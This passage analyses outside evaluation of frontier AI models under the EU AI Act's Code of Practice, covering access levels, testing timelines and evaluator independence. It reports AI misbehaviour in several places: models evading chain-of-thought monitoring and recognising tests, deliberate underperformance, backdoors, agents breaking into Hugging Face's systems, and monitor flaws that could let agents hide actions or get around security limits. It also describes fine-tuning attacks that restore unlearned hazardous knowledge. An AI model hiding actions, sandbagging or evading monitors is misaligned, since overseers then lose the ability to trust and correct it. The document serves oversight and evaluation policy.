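Other companies made similar complaints. A joint industry statement published by EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, included the mandatory involvement of third parties among the requirements it called "unnecessarily complex, burdensome, and beyond the scope of the AI Act". The law firm Slaughter and May also noted in *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* that the industry objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments.

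On the other side, the think tank interface called stringent third-party assessments "vital" to the integrity of safety processes and the protection of citizens' rights. Its *Position Statement* described mandatory assessment before release as arguably the most contentious measure of the drafting process. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argued that outsiders also needed to examine a model's internal workings, since tests of its outputs alone could miss hidden risks.

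The industry was right that the Act does not require outside testing. That objection is weaker against a voluntary code than against a law, because a company that dislikes the duty can decline to sign, though the AI Office may then demand more information from it. The shortage of evaluators was the more serious objection, because a duty that nobody can fulfil would either block releases or encourage companies to hire unqualified people.

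The final text of July 2025 keeps the duty to bring in outside evaluators but allows for the shortage of qualified ones. Microsoft had proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when the model posed more risk than existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors were available. The first and third conditions have close counterparts in the final exemptions, which cover similar models and failed searches for assessors, but there is no exemption for in-house expertise. A company with excellent internal testers must still bring in outsiders, which makes sense if the purpose is to check the company's judgement as well as to supplement its skills.

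Supporters of a stronger duty got firmer wording than in the first draft, as the general qualifier "as appropriate" and the grace period were dropped. But the duty also became narrower. Appendix 3.5 covers tests of the model. It does not require outsiders to review the company's framework or its other evidence, and it does not name the AI Office as a possible tester.

### A calendar for outside testing

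The Code gives 20 business days as an example of how long a public call might stay open, and "at least" 20 business days as an example of a testing period appropriate for most risks and methods. Neither figure is a fixed minimum. A provider that already works with a suitable evaluator does not need a public call, and a familiar test might take less time. A new test could take much longer, because the testing period has to cover designing the tests, fixing bugs and analysing the results.

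A provider that follows both examples in sequence needs 40 business days, or eight weeks. For a release on Monday 30 November 2026, it would have to open its call on 5 October, ignoring public holidays. That schedule leaves no time to choose an evaluator, sign a contract, or act on the results. Allowing two weeks for the first two tasks together and two more for the last would bring the total to 12 weeks.

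| Step | Eight-week schedule | Twelve-week schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Public call | 5–30 October | 7 September–2 October |
| Selection and contract | No time allowed | 5–16 October |
| Outside testing | 2–27 November | 19 October–13 November |
| Response to the findings | No time allowed | 16–27 November |
| Release | 30 November | 30 November |

Bringing in outside evaluators need not delay a release by two or three months. A provider often knows during training that its model will exceed the computing threshold and may need outside evaluation, so it can run the call for evaluators while training continues. Several evaluators can also test for different risks at the same time.

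The testing period is harder to move because evaluators need a model that closely resembles the one to be released. In the eight-week schedule, that model must be ready by 2 November. If the provider keeps training it until the end of the month, the outside results may no longer apply, and a large improvement in the final weeks could require further testing.

### What the AI Office learns about the outside work

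The Model Report must include any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. Evaluators decide whether to publish their findings, and a provider does not endorse a report by including it. If outsiders tested the model, the provider must explain why it chose them. It must also describe the access and resources it gave them, or arrange for the evaluators to give the Office this information directly. If no outsider tested the model, the provider must justify its use of an exemption.

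These rules make it hard for a provider to leave out an unfavourable report that already exists. But they do not expressly require the evaluator to write a report, and a strict confidentiality agreement might limit what the provider passes on.

The Office may also receive the material late. A provider that uses the 15-day extension for its Model Report must explain in an interim report whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision. It can submit the evaluators' own reports and its detailed case for an exemption later, with the full version, so the Office might learn only after the release why the provider considered itself exempt.

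### Access after release

A separate duty begins once the model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model so that they can help monitor its risks. The access covers:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question;
- that version's chains of thought, if available, which are the steps of reasoning a model writes out before it answers;
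- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, along with its chains of thought where available.

With the last of these, evaluators can separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. If the public version refuses to write attack code, they can test whether it would write good code once someone got past the refusal. The provider may give access through an API, on its own premises or hardware, or as downloadable parameters. It can apply stricter security to the more sensitive versions and let fewer people use them.

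Evaluators apply for this access, and the provider must publish the criteria it uses to select them. The exemption for similar models applies here too, but a provider that was exempt from outside testing before release because it couldn't find an evaluator must still give outside evaluators access to the model afterwards.

Measure 3.5 also lets the provider use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and bars it from training its models on their test inputs or the model's outputs without express permission. Otherwise, a provider could train a model to handle the evaluators' particular questions well, which would improve its score in the next round without making it much safer.

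A signatory must not retaliate against evaluators by legal or technical means because of their tests or publications. For example, it could not sue them or block their accounts for sending harmful requests to test safeguards. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public, or use their findings as threats, and they must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The ban does not mention commercial pressure, so a company might still decline to hire a critical evaluator again.

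The disclosure procedure must not let the company delay or block publication of findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. If an evaluator reported a serious flaw on 7 December 2026, a week after the release in the calendar above, any delay would normally have to end by 18 January 2027, again ignoring holidays. That gives the company six weeks to fix the flaw before others can read about it and exploit it.

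The company may extend the delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. An obvious example would be a method for removing a model's safeguards against biological weapons, particularly if the company had no fix. But the company makes the initial judgement, and the findings most likely to justify a longer delay would also embarrass it most. The Code sets no maximum length for the extension and gives the evaluator no way to appeal.

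## How much of the model an evaluator gets to see

A company can hire an outside evaluator and still show it very little of the model. Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires signatories to give every team that evaluates a model for the full assessment adequate access, information, time and other resources. The same terms apply to outside evaluators and the company's own staff.

### What Appendix 3.4 calls adequate

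A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts a prompt into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and gives every possible next token a score. It then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Someone who reads only the finished text sees just one of many possible answers and can't see the calculation behind it.

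The text of the Code published by the Future of Life Institute lists several kinds of deeper access that evaluators should have "as appropriate":

- Logits are the raw scores for each possible next token, and they convert into probabilities. Suppose a model puts a probability of 30% on the right answer to a multiple-choice question. An evaluator who can only read answers would have to ask 100 times to estimate that figure with a standard error of about 5 points. With the logits, one run is enough, provided the model answers without reasoning at length first.
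- Activations are the numbers inside the layers. An evaluator can train a probe, a simple detector that looks for patterns in these numbers, to find signs that a model is underperforming on purpose.
- Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input or a parameter changed slightly. An evaluator can use them to search for wording that gets past a refusal, which is faster than guessing.
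- Chains of thought help to show whether a model tried a task and failed or chose not to try.
- The version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, shows what the model can do once refusals are out of the way.

Chains of thought are becoming less reliable for evaluators. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and that it showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. Finding nothing suspicious in such a model's reasoning is therefore less reassuring than it used to be. Activations may then matter more, although they are harder to interpret.

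Evaluators should also receive information suited to the risk and the method, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything), relevant training data, test sets and earlier results. The system prompt can explain a refusal that would otherwise look like inability. The training data can show whether the model was trained on the test questions. Earlier results help outside evaluators test areas the company did not.

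Computing power matters most in tests of agents. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the model needs eight hours for each, and the evaluator runs every task three times. One copy of the model would take 2,400 hours, or 100 days. Fifty copies running at once would finish in two days, which leaves time to find a software fault and run everything again. Appendix 3.4 therefore requires a budget for long, parallel and repeated runs, as well as engineering support to find faults and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

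The Code's examples of suitable qualifications for testers include a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, and three years of work in the field. A signatory may accept an outside evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff. The signatory may not store or analyse outside evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission.

How much access an evaluator can insist on depends on what "appropriate" means. The Code's glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Best practice is what providers accept as the best available method, while the state of the art goes further, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. A company that wants to show less will prefer best practice. However, one of the Code's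 recitals says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to make these standards concrete. It treats model access, model information and time separately, since a company can give evaluators a lot of one and little of another.

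With black-box access, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on data of their choice. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change activations, gradients and logits, and can fine-tune the model towards any objective they define. None of these levels requires the developer to hand over the parameters, because the evaluator can work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers.

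The authors combine the three matters into Access Levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the level below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Questions and answers; chains of thought; versions saved during training; a helpful-only version; the option to switch off filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; token probabilities; control over how the model picks tokens; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards any objective; direct access to the filters |
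| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt and tools; brief statements about internal results; how the filters work and perform | Configuration of tools and data access; detailed account of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data; design of the scaffolding; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
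| Standard in the Code, as the authors read it | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested use | Minor updates; low systemic risk | Large gains in ability | Step changes in ability; releases that depend on the results |

The levels do not exactly match the three kinds of box access. For example, AL2 leaves out activations, although the authors class a limited view of them as grey-box access.

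More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who can see token probabilities needs fewer samples and so less time. But the authors do not think the different kinds can replace each other. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a model's behaviour, is very hard to find from the outside, even for someone with the full training data.

The match with the Code's standards is Charnock and colleagues' own judgment, based on public information about what companies provide, and they accept that others may read the Code differently. They put AL2 at the state of the art because companies have already offered parts of it. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their filters and details of how they work. Charnock and colleagues put AL3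 beyond the state of the art because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Their reading seems too lenient in places. They call AL1 the minimum for a frontier model, but AL1 does not include fine-tuning. The Code lists fine-tuning as a technique for drawing out a model's full ability and fine-tuning attacks as a way to test safeguards, and both provisions cover outside evaluations. AL1 would therefore probably fall short for a new flagship model. They also warn that meeting best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

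The glossary also refers to the forefront of *research*. Researchers have published white-box methods and used them on open models, so the AI Office could reasonably count some of AL3 as state of the art already. The authors' standard of 20 business days for evaluators is stricter than industry practice, since few companies have given them that long.

### What deeper access reveals

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared what testers find by prompting a model and by modifying it. They used eight methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to "unlearn" biological knowledge that could be used for harm, and saved eight versions of the model for each method. They also included one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

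Researchers tested each model on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores about 25%. They then tried to restore the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model itself by altering its activations, removing some of its parameters or fine-tuning it.

The original model scored 70%. After unlearning by a method called representation rerouting, it scored 26%. The best prompting attack raised this only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. Another method, erasure of language memory, reduced the score to 24%. The best prompt raised it to 38%, and tampering raised it to 71%.

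Fine-tuning on biology papers probably uncovered answers the model already knew rather than teaching them, because the score recovered faster than a model would be expected to learn a field of biology. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Tampering can also give a cautious estimate for closed models, whose users can only write prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompting attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then supplied its own attacks, which most of the researchers had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 models. Fine-tuning is therefore a good guide to what a future prompt might achieve, but not a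 firm upper limit.

Deeper access did not help with the original model, which had no suppressed knowledge to recover. The best prompt raised its score to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%. So the benefit of deeper access depends on whether a model has hidden abilities.

Che and colleagues tested versions of one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. The gap they found came from knowledge that the researchers had deliberately suppressed, which may be a poor stand-in for an AI that chooses to underperform. But fine-tuning, which evaluators get at AL2, was especially effective at recovering the suppressed knowledge, so the experiment is much better evidence that companies should move from AL1 to AL2 than that they should go on to AL3.

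### One biology test at three levels

Suppose a company trains a new model to forget hazardous biology, and the model behaves like the rerouted one in the experiment. The company's Framework sets the threshold for one tier at a score of 50% on a multiple-choice test.

An evaluator with AL1 access finds a score of 26%, or 28% with the best prompt. The helpful-only version would probably do no better, because removing a model's refusals does not restore knowledge it has unlearned. The evaluator can conclude that no prompt they tried brought the knowledge out, but not that the knowledge is gone. If the company also supplies a version saved before the unlearning, that version might score 70%. The evaluator would then know that the model's safety in this area depends on whether the unlearning holds, but could not test whether it would hold against an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

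At AL2, the evaluator fine-tunes the model and the score rises to 66%. To check that the fine-tuning did not teach the answers, the evaluator gives the same training to a similar model that never had the knowledge. If that model stays near 25%, the original model already had the knowledge. If the company plans to let people download or fine-tune the model, it should treat the model as having reached the tier. If customers will only be able to chat with it through a filter, 66% is a cautious estimate of what a better prompt could reach, and roughly what a thief could get from stolen parameters.

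With AL3 access, the evaluator can also alter activations while the model answers, check which hazardous topics the training data covered, and read the company's full internal reports. They may learn whether the company's staff had already seen the 66%. If the score stayed low under every attack they tried, they could say with more confidence that the model lacked the knowledge, though someone might still find an attack that works.

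Evaluators would also have to check that the model was still useful. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, one method designed to resist tampering held the score to 36% under the best attack, but the model scored only about 1 out of 10 on a test of written answers, compared with almost 8 for the original.

Even at AL3, the company would not learn whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Making one takes practical skill as well as knowledge, so the evaluator would need to run an uplift study.

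### How long evaluators get in practice

Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, tabulates the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. The table also includes the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

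| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Access from 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
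| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 comes close to the Code's example of 20 business days. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If METR kept its access until the day before release, which is unclear, it had exactly 20 business days. The tests took three weeks.

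The later periods are no longer than the earlier ones. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the period in the Code's example. Apollo received a version of the same model 12 days before release and had less than 12 days to test it. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

These figures do not prove that anyone broke the Code, which sets no fixed minimum, and many companies have never disclosed how long their evaluators had. But Apollo's decision shows that if the period is too short, a company can give an evaluator access to its model and still not get the evaluator's judgement.

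Less is public about what evaluators could see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms rarely become known. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) says that most outside evaluators have worked through external interfaces. Evaluators may also learn little about a company's own tests. In one case mentioned by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI simply assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

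AISI's access to new models has been inconsistent since the spring of 2026. It tested Claude Opus 5, released in July, and Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that AISI judged the model able to attack small, weakly secured business networks once inside them. Anthropic then refused to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would withhold new models from AISI.

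OpenAI, meanwhile, offered some private evaluators more access than before. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them, which may amount to the white-box access that nobody had tried on a closed model as of January.

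Apollo will have four months, far more than any period in the table. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The agreements also focus on how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, and do not guarantee evaluators more time with each new model before release.

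Deep access is of limited use if evaluators have too little time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Three outside researchers who investigated the incident had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers considered these agents significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability.

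### Leaks, theft and staff time

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Even with AL2, someone who collects enough token probabilities can work out details of a model's design, such as its size. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Criminals could use a leaked list of successful attacks, and an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. White-box access could even help someone reconstruct some of the model's parameters.

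Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and argue that companies can probably control the risks. They rely largely on comparisons with other industries and do not estimate how often evaluators leak information. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their networks. But a stolen model could do more damage than leaked financial records, and the company could not get it back. Some of these authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from wider access.

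The most practical remedy is a controlled interface that keeps the parameters on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues think this puts AL2 "clearly within reach" today. They are probably right about fine-tuning, because the evaluator never holds a copy of the altered model and the company can delete that model after the test.

An interface still has to satisfy the Code's security rules. These suggest limiting how much output anyone can get from an unreleased model, because a large volume of output can help someone steal it. But the rules on elicitation suggest adjusting such limits so that evaluators can test thoroughly. A company could set up a separate, closely guarded connection with a higher limit for evaluators.

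Monitoring raises a similar problem. Companies usually want a record of who connected to a server and what they did there, but the Code forbids them to store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. They could record only the time and volume of each session. This would reveal an unusually large transfer of data, but probably not that an evaluator was using the model to plan an attack.

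A secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a computer, could let an evaluator put questions to a company's model without either party seeing what the other put in. At present, all parties have to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues expect that such privacy tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations. An enclave may therefore suit a short set of secret questions better than weeks of testing an agent.

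Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the most sensitive material on the company's premises and showing it to only some members of the outside team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI could summarise information that is too sensitive to share. The Hugging Face investigation is a reason for caution about such summaries. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, as writing that his AI agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An evaluator who saw only the summary could not notice such mistakes.

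All these arrangements take time from engineers and security staff, often in the weeks before a release, when they have least to spare. Under the Code, a company must also run background checks on contractors who might reasonably gain access to unreleased parameters. It can do much of this work early by agreeing standard terms, checking regular evaluators in advance and appointing one person to handle their requests. If a company following the twelve-week calendar for outside testing left the checks until it had signed the contract, it would lose part of the four weeks meant for the tests.

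## Who counts as independent, and whether outside findings change decisions

An evaluator with deep access to a model may still hesitate to criticise the company that granted the access. The Code therefore asks for outside evaluators who are independent as well as qualified. Its three qualifications cover expertise, information security and trade secrets. The last two protect the developer. None of the three mentions money or ownership, so a person could meet them all while owning shares in the developer or earning most of their income from it. Only the word "independent" could exclude such a person, and whether it does depends on how the AI Office interprets it.

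### The AI Office's scoring proposal

On 15 July 2026 the Office held an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations and proposed a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants were broadly positive but raised some concerns and suggested clarifying the criteria for financial and management independence.

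The Office's report on the workshop, published on 21 October, is not binding, and the views in it may change. But the Office also assesses whether providers comply with the Act, so a provider that hired an evaluator with a low score could expect the Office to question its choice.

Much would depend on how the Office combined the scores. If it marked qualifications and independence out of 10 and added the two marks, a skilled evaluator that gets half its income from the developer might score 9 and 3, the same total as an evaluator that scores 6 on both. A separate minimum for independence would stop providers from using an evaluator's expertise to offset its conflict of interest.

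The Office chose the workshop participants partly for their experience in testing models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Some of them therefore probably advised on criteria that would apply to their own organisations, which is hard to avoid while so few people test models. The workshop did not cover experts whom the Commission appoints to test models on its behalf.

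### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

In most outside evaluations, the developer chooses the evaluator and decides what it may see. The developer may also pay for the work and have a say in what the evaluator publishes.

An evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if nobody makes a threat. A developer can also pick the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. One commenter on an earlier inquiry by NTIA, an American government agency, thought market incentives would probably favour lax audits and that government should therefore help protect auditors' independence.

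Payment adds to the pressure on outside assessors to please the company. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates its assessors with money or subsidised computing, whether or not their results are positive. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but an assessor may still hope for another contract.

METR avoids much of this problem because it does not accept compensation for its evaluations. Donations fund it, so a developer can't threaten its ability to pay staff. Its list of updates records about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR free access to models and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdraws access to an unreleased model, METR can't use donations to replace that access.

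A possible sale can also create a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator whose owners hoped for such an offer would have a reason to avoid embarrassing the potential buyer. Goodfire's reported refusal suggests that its owners had other priorities, but a rule on independence also has to cover evaluators whose owners would accept.

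Developers can also influence what the public learns. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public summary. METR disclosed this at the top of the summary, but readers still could not tell what the team would have refused to approve, or whether METR wrote more cautiously because it expected the review.

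In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Their concern is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be important evidence of risk. For example, a new training method might explain why a model has become better at deceiving its monitors.

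### Standard terms, shared funds and accreditation

One remedy is for evaluators to agree on minimum terms and refuse to work without them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has a standard set of terms called AEF-1. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites early adoption of AEF-1 by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. It also sets out the Forum's minimum requirements for independence: the developer should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, no payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control.

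Common terms mean that evaluators don't each have to negotiate alone, but evaluators still have to insist on them every time. The Forum cites a report from 19 May 2026 as its example of METR adopting the terms. Five weeks later, METR published its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's approval, so it did not have full editorial control.

Shared funding would weaken the link between a developer and the evaluator it pays. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to the origins of TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a fatal steam boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. For AI, ten developers might each pay €3 million a year into a fund that chose the evaluators, so that no developer could cut an evaluator's fee because it disliked a report.

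The boiler association also insured the boilers it inspected, so it presumably lost money when an inspector missed a fault. A fund that only paid for AI evaluations would not have that reason to be strict. Governments could pay instead, although a later government might cut the budget. Either way, developers would still control access to their models unless a law or contract required them to grant it.

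The think tank interface proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators for their competence, independence and integrity. Accreditation would keep out unqualified firms and could reassure developers that an evaluator will protect their secrets. But it would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient firm on the list. Having a fund or regulator assign evaluators would address that problem better.

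Another weakness is that readers often can't tell how much confidence an outside assessment deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would help readers see that a week of testing supports a weaker conclusion than a year inside the company. They would not make the auditor more independent, and an auditor with a conflict of interest could do a long and thorough audit and still play down the results.

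### Evaluators inside the company

A test of a finished model can show that the model sometimes hides its actions, but not whether the developer would notice if this happened on its own network. Embedded evaluators can examine this because they work inside the developer, with access to its live systems, staff and documents. They can ask the engineer who built a system about an odd result, and see sensitive material without taking it off the premises.

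METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026, according to GovAI. One employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits. An outsider who could only send prompts to a model would have had little chance of finding either.

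But the exercise at OpenAI also showed how little of an embedded evaluator's work may reach the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what was redacted.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Neither promise settled what the evaluators could examine or publish.

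The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September, with more than 100 signatories, to fill this gap. Besides the terms on ownership and payment, it asks developers to:

- bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff;
- let evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with redactions only for a limited time and to protect a short list of critical interests;
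- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and ensure that unwelcome findings do not cost them their funding;
- give them the same relevant access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of METR, Transluce, SecureBio and FAR.AI. These four groups could gain work if developers agreed to the letter's conditions. That interest helps explain why the letter covers what developers owe evaluators more fully than how to check the evaluators, but it does not make the conditions wrong. The groups' staff also know better than most people how developers can obstruct an evaluation.

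GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* covers seven practical questions: what evaluators should examine, how they get information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect them, what they publish, and whom they alert to a serious problem. Its answers are more specific than the Forum's. It recommends that evaluators examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security limits on those agents, and whether models behave as intended. They should work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. Developers should be able to redact sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators should say whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

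GovAI also recommends making a senior employee formally accountable for the company's response. If a serious problem is not resolved, the evaluators should be able to take it to the board. The company should then publish which recommendations it will adopt and report its progress. Without this procedure, an embedded evaluator might find a dangerous flaw and have nobody to tell except the team responsible for it.

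### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

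METR has the highest of three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval, while those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights. Anthropic also expects evaluators to be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

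Anthropic likened its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is useful for describing access but misleading about independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic selected METR and offered the access voluntarily.

OpenAI's four agreements of 16 November are narrower:

| Evaluator | Subject of the assessment | Publication |
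|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
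| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Mowshowitz points out that none of these assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI agreed to examine one training run. The two have provisionally agreed on a wider review of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

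Critics also object to the limits on talking to staff. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said employees matter because they help outsiders find their blind spots.

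Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Under the agreement, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means, such as the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it also means Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation when an employee's word is the only evidence.

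OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz argues that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon.

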